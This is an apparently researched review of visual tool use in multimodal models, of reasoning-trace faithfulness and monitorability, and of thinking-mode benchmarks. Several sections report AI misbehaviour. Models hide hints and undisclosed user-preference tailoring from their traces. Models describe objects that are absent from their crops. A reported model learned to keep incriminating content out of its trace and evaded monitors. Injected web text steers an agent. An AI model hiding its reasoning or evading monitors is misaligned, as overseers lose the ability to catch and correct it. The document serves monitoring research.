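R(τ) = R_acc(τ) + R_format(τ) + 1[R_acc(τ) > 0] · R_tool(τ)

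The terms reward a correct answer, the right format and the use of the crop tool. The factor 1[R_acc(τ) > 0] is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no tool bonus for a wrong answer.

Zheng and colleagues also trained versions with other rewards and one that reasoned only in text. HR-Bench tests small details in images of about 4,000 or 8,000 pixels across. Scores are percentages:

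| Training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Text reasoning only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Cropping, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Cropping, bonus regardless of the answer | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Cropping, bonus only for correct answers | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Training DeepEyes to crop images raised its V\* score by 18.9 points, but text-only training raised it by 17.3. Text-only training was also slightly better on HR-Bench 4K, despite the paper's claim that cropping won on every benchmark. Cropping made a large difference only on the 8K images, where it scored nearly 12 points higher than text-only training.

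Without a bonus, DeepEyes soon stopped cropping. Once trained, it could also use an unfamiliar tool. When Zheng and colleagues described a rotation tool in its prompt, its score on reading text in randomly rotated images rose from 80.1% to 83.6%.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, started from the same Qwen model but first fine-tuned it on 7,500 worked examples. Their model can zoom into an image or select frames from a video. Its reward includes a "curiosity" bonus for using these operations:

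r′ = r + α · max(H − u, 0) · z + β · min(N − n, 0)

- r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- u is the share of attempts at the question that use an image operation, and H is the target share.
- z is 1 if this attempt uses an image operation, and 0 otherwise.
- n is the number of operations in the attempt, and N is the number allowed without a penalty.
- α and β set the size of the bonus and the penalty.

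If H is 0.5 and two of eight attempts zoom in, each of those two gets a bonus of 0.25α. Once four of the eight zoom in, the bonus is zero, so it helps the model practise a new skill without permanently rewarding extra crops.

Pixel Reasoner's score on V\* rose from 70.4% to 84.3%, and it gained three to six points on tests of counting, video and infographics. When Su and colleagues removed the curiosity bonus, the share of training attempts with image operations fell from about 55% to zero, but the model still scored 81.1% on V\*. Most of the improvement on V\* therefore didn't require zooming.

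The bonus can also encourage tool calls that don't contribute to the answer. Su and colleagues trained one version without examples of recovering from a bad crop. Its image operations failed more and more often, but it kept attempting them to earn the bonus and worked out the answer in text. DeepEyes's rule would not prevent this, because a useless crop followed by a correct answer still earns the tool bonus.

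### Writing code to edit the image

Thyme writes Python instead of choosing from fixed operations. One program can crop a region, rotate it and increase its contrast, and the model can also use code for calculations. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 500,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on questions that included 10,000 about small objects in high-resolution photographs. The reward is:

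reward = result · (1 + 0.5 · consistency) + 0.5 · format

A correct answer in the right format earns 2.0 if it follows from the reasoning and 1.5 if it does not. A wrong answer earns at most 0.5, even if it follows from the reasoning. The consistency term compares the answer only with the written reasoning, so it can't detect reasoning that misdescribes the image.

Zhang and colleagues set Thyme's temperature to 0 when it writes code and to 1 when it reasons in text, instead of giving it a bonus for running code. Random sampling had produced many programs with small errors, such as a stray space in a variable name, and the model learned to avoid code because these programs failed.

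*DeepEyesV2* (2025) adds web search to code execution, and the model can alternate between the two in one trajectory. For example, it could crop an unfamiliar logo and then look up the company. Larger open-weight models can use code in the same way, and Moonshot gave Kimi K2.6 a Python tool for its image tests.

Code can also draw on an image. The scientific model in *S1-VL* (2026) can add auxiliary lines, boxes and keypoints. All its programs for one question share a session, so later code can build on earlier results. In a geometry problem, the model could draw a line between two corners and then inspect the new diagram. Drawing with code leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Some models instead generate a new image as a reasoning aid, but Zhang and colleagues note that this is slow and often loses fine detail from the original.

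Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, compare these four models with their shared starting point:

| Model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no image tools | 78.5 | 71.6 | 67.9 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.3 | 72.6 | 66.1 |
| DeepEyes | 85.6 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| Thyme | 82.2 | 77.0 | 72.0 |
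| DeepEyesV2 | 81.8 | 77.9 | 73.8 |

DeepEyes gains only 7.1 points on V\* in this comparison, while Zheng and colleagues reported a gain of 18.9. The starting model scores higher here than in their report and DeepEyes scores lower, perhaps because the prompts or image settings differ. The two code-writing models do better than the two zooming models on HR-Bench 4K but worse on V\*, so a larger choice of operations doesn't help on every test.

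### Taking the tool away, or returning the wrong crop

Comparing a model before and after training mixes the effect of the tool with everything else the model learned. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* by running the same weights with and without image tools. In another test, they left the tool on but replaced every returned image with a crop from a random part of the same photograph.

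They tested six models, including two sizes of Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's open-weight vision family, and Mini-o3, an open model trained to search an image over many turns. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | V\*: no tool | Real crops | Random crops | HR-Bench 8K: no tool | Real crops | Random crops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 70.4 |
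| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 67.4 | 73.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 76.9 | 75.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 41.0 |

DeepEyes gained nothing from its crops on V\*. Thyme scored 4.8 points higher with tools on HR-Bench 8K, but it scored slightly higher still with random crops, so the content of the crops can't explain the gain. The two conditions also used different system prompts, which may have affected how Thyme reasoned.

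Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models clearly responded to what the tool returned. But their low scores with random crops overstate how much they needed the crops, since they scored between 67% and 84% with only the whole image. They often noticed that the returned image was not the one they had requested and tried again until they ran out of tool calls. On V\*, this happened in 85% of Mini-o3's runs and 59% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. When the researchers made the models answer when they reached the limit, accuracy recovered only partly.

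Even models that respond to their crops don't always benefit from them. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a test with real-world photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.0% with tools and 54.7% without. Mini-o3 gained 21.3 points from tools on VisualProbe, another visual search test. But on some V\* questions that it could answer directly, it cropped irrelevant regions until it failed.

*VisualNeedle* (2026) found a stronger dependence on the crops in scenes packed with information. Accuracy fell when the crops were blurred, pixelated or replaced with black images. Random crops did not provide the same benefit as the ones the models requested. Together, these results suggest that how much image tools help depends on the model and on how much the question requires a closer look.

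### Measuring the effect of one crop

Wang and colleagues also measured what each crop contributed. They stopped the model before and after a call and read the probability it gave to each answer option. The gap g is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong one. The value of a crop, which they call its visual evidence gain, is:

VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random

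Suppose the gap is 0.05 before a call, 0.85 after the real crop and 0.30 after a random one. The real crop increased the gap by 0.80, but 0.25 of that came from making a call at all, so the visual evidence gain is 0.55.

These are the averages on V\*:

| Model | Growth of the gap, real crop | Growth of the gap, random crop | Visual evidence gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
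| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

DeepEyes became much more confident in the correct answer after a call, but 87% of that increase also occurred with an irrelevant crop. Qwen3-VL-8B made more use of its crops, but 64% of its calls came when the gap was already above 0.95 and a crop could add almost nothing. The average gain from its other calls was 0.55.

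The researchers then looked for runs in which the model used the tool well, meaning that it was not already nearly certain of the correct answer, at least one crop helped, and it stopped in time. These runs made up 8% of DeepEyes's runs on V\*, 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 45% of Mini-o3's, and accounted for most of the accuracy gained from tools.

That last result follows partly from the definition, because a run qualifies only if a crop moved the model towards the correct answer. If every crop in a run moved the model away from the correct answer, the run counts as "Calling Without Looking", even though the crops affected the answer. This matters for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose crops had an average gain of −0.20 in runs that ended with a wrong answer.

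### Describing objects that are not in the crop

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models describe their crops correctly. They replaced the first crop in each V\* run with one that contained the object in question or one that did not, then checked what the model wrote next. FaithTwI is the model they trained themselves:

| Model | Said a visible object was absent | Said an absent object was visible | Correct overall |
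| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes reported the object almost regardless of what the crop contained. In one example, the researchers replaced the returned crops with a random image and a black one, and Pixel Reasoner and DeepEyes still reported the target. CodeV had the opposite problem, even though its training had rewarded it for zooming into the right region.

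Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to find out how this develops. The model's accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of reporting absent objects rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suspect that many training questions could be answered without zooming, so the model was rewarded for correct answers even when it ignored the crop.

They therefore selected training questions according to this rule:

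accuracy with the right crop supplied − accuracy with the whole image alone ≥ δ

Here δ is the smallest improvement they accept. They measure both accuracies with the current model, so a question drops out once the model no longer needs the crop. They also reward correct answers given without a tool when the model can reliably answer that way.

The resulting model, FaithTwI, scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K with cropping and 71.5% without. The selection rule accounts for little of its accuracy in describing crops. The model still described them correctly 91.9% of the time without the rule and the extra reward, but only 51.9% of the time without its 1,000 worked examples. Some of those examples show a model recovering after a crop that misses the target, which is close to what the test measures.

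The selection rule helped keep the tool in use. When Zhao and colleagues removed it but kept the reward for direct answers, the model almost stopped cropping within 24 training steps.

### What a crop tells an observer

The tool call for a crop gives the coordinates of the region the model looked at, so anyone with the original image can cut out the same region and check whether it contains the sign. The log should also include the image that the tool returned, because software may change the request. Thyme's sandbox, for instance, adjusts any box that extends beyond the edge of the image.

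The crop does not show how the model read the pixels. The image tokens are lists of numbers, so an observer has to rely on the model's written description. DeepEyes's descriptions were wrong for nearly every crop that missed its target. Even when the crop and the description are right, the answer may have come from the whole photograph, which remains in the context. In about 58% of the runs that Wang and colleagues classed as calling without looking, the model had written its final answer in its reasoning before it called the tool.

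Anyone running an open-weight model can test this by returning a black or random image and checking whether the description and the answer change. Outsiders can't do the same with o3 or o4-mini, because OpenAI doesn't let them replace the images the models receive during reasoning.

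## What an observer can inspect and how far to trust it

### What each setup leaves on record

An open-weight model leaves an observer much more to inspect than a closed service that hides its traces:

| Part of the record | Open weights, thinking | Open weights, non-thinking | Closed service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact prompt string | Yes | Yes | No, only the messages and settings sent |
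| Reasoning trace | Yes | Empty | A summary or nothing |
| Tool calls and their inputs | Yes | Yes | For tools that the developer runs |
| Tool results | Yes | Yes | For tools that the developer runs |
| Final answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal activations | Yes | Yes | No |

Customers of a company that hosts an open-weight model have an intermediate level of access. Thinking Machines Lab's service for Inkling returns the trace in separate blocks before the answer, but this kind of interface provides text but not the model's activations.

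Activations are the numbers that the network's layers compute for each token. If a model has 64 layers and each passes on 5,120 numbers per token, a 4,000-token trace produces about 2.6 gigabytes of them at two bytes each. An operator can save just the tokens and recompute the activations later by running the same weights over them, apart from small rounding differences. Interpreting the activations is harder, and Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) expect that practical tools for this will need further breakthroughs, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

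### Checking a short transcript

In the earlier example about Iceland's population density, the model searched the web, chose between two population figures, divided in Python and answered "about 3.8 people per square kilometre". The log supports some of its statements better than others:

| Statement | What the log can confirm | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two population figures are from different years | The saved search results contain both figures and their dates | Whether either figure is correct |
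| The model used 390,000 because it is newer | The Python call contains 390,000 | Whether the date was the reason |
| 390,000 / 103,000 = 3.786 | Anyone can run the code again | Nothing |
| The size is plausible | Only that the model wrote this | Whether it compared the result with anything |
| The answer is about 3.8 | It matches the program's output | Nothing |

The answer depends on the model's choice of 390,000, and an observer can't tell from the log why the model chose it. The model may have picked that figure because it was newer, because it came first in the results, or because it was close to a number the model had seen in training.

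An operator with the weights can test the stated reason. They swap the two dates in the saved results, leave the figures where they are and let the model continue from that point 100 times. One run would not be enough, since the software picks tokens partly at random. If the model now usually picks the other figure, the date probably mattered. If it still picks 390,000, the reason stated in the trace was wrong.

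### What tools add, and what they hide

The harness writes the log of tool calls, so the log is evidence independent of the model's account. If a model claims to have checked a second source and the log contains no second search, the claim is false. The harness can also record the time of each call. The operator can reproduce a code run if they keep the input files and the versions of the software it used.

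Tools can also tie an answer more closely to the steps before it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested eight models on four datasets in which the model first fills in an intermediate structure, such as a marking rubric for a student's chemistry answer, and then gives a result that should follow from it. When the models passed the structure to a tool instead of working from it in text, the measured gap in faithfulness nearly disappeared. On the chemistry task, the gap was at most 0.02 for the larger models. This is roughly what one would expect, because a program has to use the input it receives. The result doesn't show that the model filled in the rubric for the reasons it gave.

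A long program can hide work, however. If it filters a dataset, skips the rows that cause errors and prints one number, the log will contain the code and the number but none of the values in between. Delegating part of a task to a sub-agent, a separate model session with its own context, hides even more, because the main transcript may contain only the sub-agent's report. The sub-agent's reasoning and tool calls are in a separate log, which may not have been saved.

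Web pages change, so an address and a date don't preserve what the model read. The operator has to save the returned text.

Retention rules remove old reasoning from the model's context, but the operator can still keep it in a log. An observer reading that log needs to know which reasoning the model could still read at each step. The operator can record this by saving the exact string sent with every request. These strings also show where a harness replaced part of a long session with a summary, which may have left out something important.

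The length of a transcript can itself make it hard to inspect. A session of 300 calls at 1,000 tokens per step produces 300,000 tokens, or roughly 225,000 words, which would take a person 15 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Operators therefore use monitors, automated systems (often other language models) that read transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to review.

A monitor should read the model's actions as well as its trace. *Mind the GAP* (2026) defines a warning signal for cases in which the model explicitly mentions a risk in its trace but makes a forbidden tool call anyway. Someone who read only the trace might take the mention of risk as a good sign.

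Finally, text from a web page or an email can steer the reasoning. The trace sometimes makes this obvious, as in an example from Korbak and colleagues: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". But outside text can also influence an answer without the trace saying so.

### Less to read in non-thinking mode

The model wrote 440 tokens in the Iceland example, of which 330 were reasoning. In non-thinking mode, it would write only 110 tokens to make the same calls, and an observer would see 390,000 in the Python call with no explanation of how the model chose that number.

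Reasoning that leaks into the visible answer restores some of this text, but it may reveal less than a trace would. Korbak and colleagues note that when a model without reasoning training writes out its steps, they are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. A reasoning model's trace can contain things that training would penalise in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

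*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models with naturally worded prompts instead of planted hints. It found that thinking models were generally more faithful than non-thinking ones, but still sometimes showed biases they never mentioned or took clearly illogical shortcuts to an answer.

### Why traces can be useful evidence

A trace is faithful if it shows what determined the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict what the model will do. A trace can be monitorable without being faithful, for example if it contains a plan to delete a user's files but gives a false motive. It can also be faithful but of little use to a monitor, if it records the true motive in garbled text.

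*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that do not require knowing what happened inside the model. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage measures whether it contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The paper presents them as an early warning of declining monitorability and does not claim that they measure faithfulness.

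Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect traces to be informative. First, a single forward pass allows only a limited number of dependent steps, so any longer series has to go through the text. Second, models first learn from human writing, so they normally use words in ways that people understand.

The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This is less dependable because training or circumstances can change that tendency.

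The necessity argument is strong, but it shows only that some of the reasoning behind a hard task must be in the trace. The part that matters for safety might be short enough to stay inside the network. Some harmful actions, such as deleting the wrong directory, also take little reasoning. For tasks like these, a harmless-looking trace is only weak evidence that the model is safe, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge.

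### Hints that the trace does not mention

The usual test of faithfulness is to add a hint to a question and see whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and six times with different hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The faithfulness rate is:

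runs in which the hint changed the answer and the trace acknowledges it / runs in which the hint changed the answer

A hint counts as having changed the answer if the model switched to the option the hint suggested. This happened in 10,276 runs, excluding those with a sixth type of hint that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

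Young also classified the same runs with keyword rules, backed by a panel of three other models for unclear cases. The results by type of hint show how much depends on the method:

| Hint | Runs | Sonnet judge | Keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
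| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ by 43 points when the hint is a professor's opinion. This is probably because the keyword rules accept any mention of the professor, while the judge looks for signs that the answer depended on the hint. Many traces seem to mention the opinion without presenting it as the reason for the answer.

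Young reports that Chen and colleagues found lower rates in 2025 with the same kinds of hints, 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, which used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single faithfulness percentage unless they also know which hints and judge the test used.

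Neither the number of active parameters nor the length of the trace predicted faithfulness well. Among the models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B scored 56.3% and Olmo 3.1 32B Think scored 81.0%. Young concludes that training method and model family matter more than size. The evidence for this is limited because there were only 12 models, and they differ in many ways at once.

The experiment also shows that someone who reads only the final answer will usually miss the hint's influence. By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment in their answers. A simpler explanation is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question gives little reason to discuss the prompt.

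*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint may lead the model to consider different facts, and the facts it writes down may then determine its answer. The trace would be incomplete, but it would still show reasoning that led to the answer. A trace can also mention a hint that had no effect.

An operator with the weights can measure how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. Suppose a model picks option B 10% of the time without a hint and 70% of the time with one. The operator takes traces written with the hint, removes the hint from the prompt and lets the model answer from those traces. If the model then picks B 65% of the time, most of the effect came through the written reasoning, whereas if it picks B only 15% of the time, most of it did not.

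*Thought Branches* (2025) uses a related method, generating many continuations from different points in a trace. This can show whether a hint acts through one early sentence or through a slight bias that builds up throughout. These methods need many runs per question, so they suit investigations of particular cases better than routine monitoring.

### When the influence comes through a tool

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent also gets information from files, emails and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the hint's location affects faithfulness. In one scenario, the model is asked about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and also receives material that reveals the user's politics. This material appears either in the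 user's message or in a tool result. It either summarises the user's views or consists of raw records, such as Slack messages or emails, from which the model has to infer them.

For each of 15 open-weight models, the researchers measured how often the answer followed the user's preference (F). They also measured the share of those answers whose trace stated a decision to tailor the response (V). From these they calculated the rate of unverbalised adoption:

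U = F · (1 − V)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those have a trace that states the decision, U is 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2. This test is stricter than looking for a mention, because a trace that mentions the user's politics without stating a decision to act on them counts as unverbalised.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool, even though the wording was identical. U was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tool results. The models also disclosed less with raw records than with summaries, even when they had rated both about equally clear.

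Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, since each question had two sides and answers followed the preference between 43% and 58% of the time. If tool results influenced the models less than user messages did, more of the matching answers in the tool-result cases would be coincidental, and their traces would contain no decision to follow the preference. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by using only questions on which the same model took no firm position without the extra material. The true difference between user messages and tool results may therefore be smaller than the measured one.

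Asking models for more disclosure did not reliably help. When told to attribute every relevant fact to its source, seven models showed a smaller difference in disclosure between tool results and user messages, and four showed a larger one. In four of the seven, the difference shrank largely because disclosure got worse for user messages.

More reasoning helped some models. U fell in both gpt-oss models as effort rose from low to high. In gpt-oss-120b, raising effort from medium to high lowered U by 0.05 to 0.12, depending on the condition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed no clear change between its high and max settings. Inkling improved in only one of four conditions when the researchers raised its effort from 0.70 to 0.99. The comparisons for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Inkling started at fairly high settings, so they don't show how the models' low effort levels compare.

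The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score as a monitor how much each answer had been tailored to the user. They measured its accuracy as the chance that a transcript with tailoring gets a higher score than one without, so guessing would give 0.5. The monitor reached 0.71 to 0.73 when it saw both the answer and the trace. Adding the trace to the answer raised accuracy by 0.010 to 0.019 when the preference was in the user's message, and by amounts too small to distinguish from zero when the preference came through a tool.

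An older and weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.020 to 0.027 from the trace in every condition. The stronger monitor may have recognised most of the tailoring from the answer alone. These gains are small, but political tailoring is usually visible in the answer. A trace could add much more when a model reaches a normal-looking result in an unacceptable way, such as copying a leaked solution.

### How training can change what a trace reveals

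Training a model to write traces that look better may make them less informative. If a developer penalises traces that contain a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the plan down. OpenAI therefore put no direct training pressure on the traces of gpt-oss. The model card cites OpenAI's earlier finding that models trained against "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them while continuing to misbehave. Without that pressure, the raw traces may contain offensive or harmful text.

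Korbak and colleagues note that training the answer to look good can also change the trace, even when the reward leaves the trace out, because the same weights usually produce both. This could matter especially for hybrid models, because developers train their non-thinking mode on answers alone. Korbak and colleagues also warn that length penalties could make a model skip important steps. DeepSeek used such penalties to train V4's modes, so a short trace from V4 may leave out more than a long one.

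They leave open whether developers should ever train the trace, because direct supervision might teach a model to reason more safely, and that benefit could outweigh some loss of monitorability. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its closed model GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes evaded the company's monitors.

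Shorter traces give a monitor less to work with, but they are unlikely to fully explain Astra's lower monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". Gizmodo also quotes the card's finding that telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its trace disproportionately. In Gema and colleagues' experiment, a similar notice had only small effects on open-weight models, and those effects varied by model.

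OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depend partly on the trace, some of the difference could be due to less informative traces rather than better behaviour.

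OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly counts metagaming (reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored) only when it is written in the trace. OpenAI revised that part of the card six days after publication to emphasise this limitation.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the necessity argument, but the risk would extend to harder tasks if a model could do more reasoning without writing it down.

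### Looped models and unwritten reasoning

A looped model sends each token through some of its layers several times before it writes the next one. This increases the number of steps it can do in sequence without adding weights:

effective depth = layers used once + number of loops · layers in the loop

Thinking Machines Lab's open-weight Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers, according to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a Russian-language article about its release. The first six and last six run once, and the middle 12 run three times, so the effective depth is 48 layers (12 + 3 · 12). A deeper model might complete every step of the earlier question about the divisors of 360 without writing any of them out.

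The company measured this effect in a research version with an adjustable number of loops. Going from one pass to three raised the time horizon for tasks without written reasoning from 16 to 37 seconds. The horizon is presumably how long such tasks take a person. On a test of consecutive logical operations, performance kept improving up to ten passes, although training had used at most five.

Thinking Machines Lab says that the traces became shorter with more loops but stayed readable, and that results on tests for hidden malicious behaviour did not get noticeably worse. These are a developer's claims about its own model. If they are true, the model still has to write out its reasoning for long tasks, since 37 seconds is far less than the hours a person needs for some programming tasks. But it may no longer need to write down a brief decision within such a task.

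Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of looping independently. They used ByteDance's open-weight Ouro models, which can run with different numbers of loops. The prompt gave the correct answer as the user's guess or supplied some other useful fact, and a monitor checked whether the trace acknowledged relying on it. Their score corrects for questions that the model could have answered anyway:

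R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

monitorability score = min(f / R, 1)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the model's success rates without and with the added information. Among successful runs with the information, f is the share that the monitor flags. If the information raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, R is 0.5, so at least half the successes depend on it. A monitor that flags 30% of the successful runs scores 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 1.

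Under stress tests that pressed the model not to disclose the information, more loops lowered monitorability on three of eight tasks. These are the scores of the 1.4-billion-parameter model in one of the two stress tests, in per cent:

| Task | 4 loops (default) | 8 loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 |

The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Shorter traces can't explain the drop, because this model's average output over all eight tasks grew from 3,745 to 4,177 tokens. Its average success rate also stayed about the same. With more loops, the model more often treated the user's guess in its traces as a check on its own work, or didn't mention it. The logic result rests on at most 50 questions, and the models are far smaller than Astra or Inkling 2 Mini, so the size of the effect may differ in larger systems.

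A looped model is not necessarily harder to monitor than an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues also tested Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. It averaged 78.8% in the same stress test, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. But the models also differ in training, which could hide an effect of looping.

It is also unclear whether looping explains Astra's decline. Forkast states as fact that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping, but Wang and colleagues describe this as speculation. They also mention another explanation, that more capable models make fewer mistakes and so write less to correct them. Anyone can count the loops in an open-weight looped model's published code and, if the model allows it, change the number of loops and rerun the test.

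## What capability evaluations show about modes and tools

DeepSeek tested V4-Pro in all three of its modes, so the differences below can't come from different weights. All the figures are the company's own, from *DeepSeek-V4*. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, a contest for school students, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions from many subjects. The last column shows the share of the non-thinking mode's failures that disappear in Max mode.

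| Test | Tools | Non-thinking | High | Max | Failures removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMMT February 2026 (maths) | No | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 93% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | No | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 85% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 63% |
| HLE | No | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Yes | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 27% |
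| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | Yes | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 22% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | Yes | 52.1 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 7% |

Turning thinking on produces most of the gain, and raising it from High to Max adds much less. On SWE-bench Verified, Max solves six more of the 500 tasks than High. Max helps more on the hardest maths problems, such as those in Apex, where the score rises from 0.4 without thinking to 27.4 at High and 38.3 at Max.

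DeepSeek also gave each mode a different context length on the knowledge and reasoning tests: 8,000 tokens for non-thinking, 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max. On maths, Max also had its own prompt, which asked for a rigorous proof. The HMMT gain therefore reflects the differences in context length and prompt as well as the change of mode.

### Why coding tasks gain less

On a contest problem, the reasoning trace is the only place where a model can try an approach, notice that it fails and start again. A model fixing a bug can do some of this with tools, by running the program, reading the error message, editing a file and running the program again. Each tool result gives it new information and another chance to correct itself, even in non-thinking mode.

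A simple calculation shows how this narrows the gap. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the model can make k independent attempts and recognise a correct one:

chance of solving the task = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task without thinking and a 60% chance with it, the gap on a single attempt is 30 points. Over five independent attempts, the chances of at least one success are 83% and 99%, and the gap is 16 points. Real attempts are not independent, however, and SWE-bench hides the tests that decide the score, so a model has to check its work with the project's existing tests and any it writes itself.

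LiveCodeBench helps separate the effect of tool feedback from that of subject matter, because it also tests programming but DeepSeek ran it without tools. Thinking removed most of the failures on that test. The comparison isn't clean, though, because contest programming resembles contest maths more than it resembles bug fixing. The context limits also differ. The coding tasks with tools allowed up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context, 64 times what the non-thinking mode had for HMMT.

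A ceiling effect may also limit the gain on SWE-bench Verified, where the four models with reported scores in DeepSeek's main comparison all fall between 80.2 and 80.8. But a ceiling can't explain the small gain on SWE-bench Pro, where V4-Pro fails almost half the tasks in every mode.

Tools do not always make extra reasoning less useful. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the smaller V4-Flash rose from 53.5 at High to 73.2 at Max, while V4-Pro rose only from 80.4 to 83.4. Web pages rarely show that a model is following the wrong lead, so the model has to work that out itself, whereas in coding a failing test is a much clearer sign of a mistake.

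*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) compares models on the same spatial puzzles with and without an environment that they move through step by step. Without the environment, Qwen3-14B solved 12.6% of the puzzles with thinking and 1.2% without thinking, roughly a tenfold advantage. In the environment, thinking still gave Qwen3's 14- and 32-billion-parameter models a three- to fivefold advantage. The advantage clearly narrowed only for the 14-billion-parameter model, since the larger model's was already 3.7-fold without the environment (5.2% against 1.4%). Moving in small steps did not replace planning, and the non-thinking models got stuck more often.

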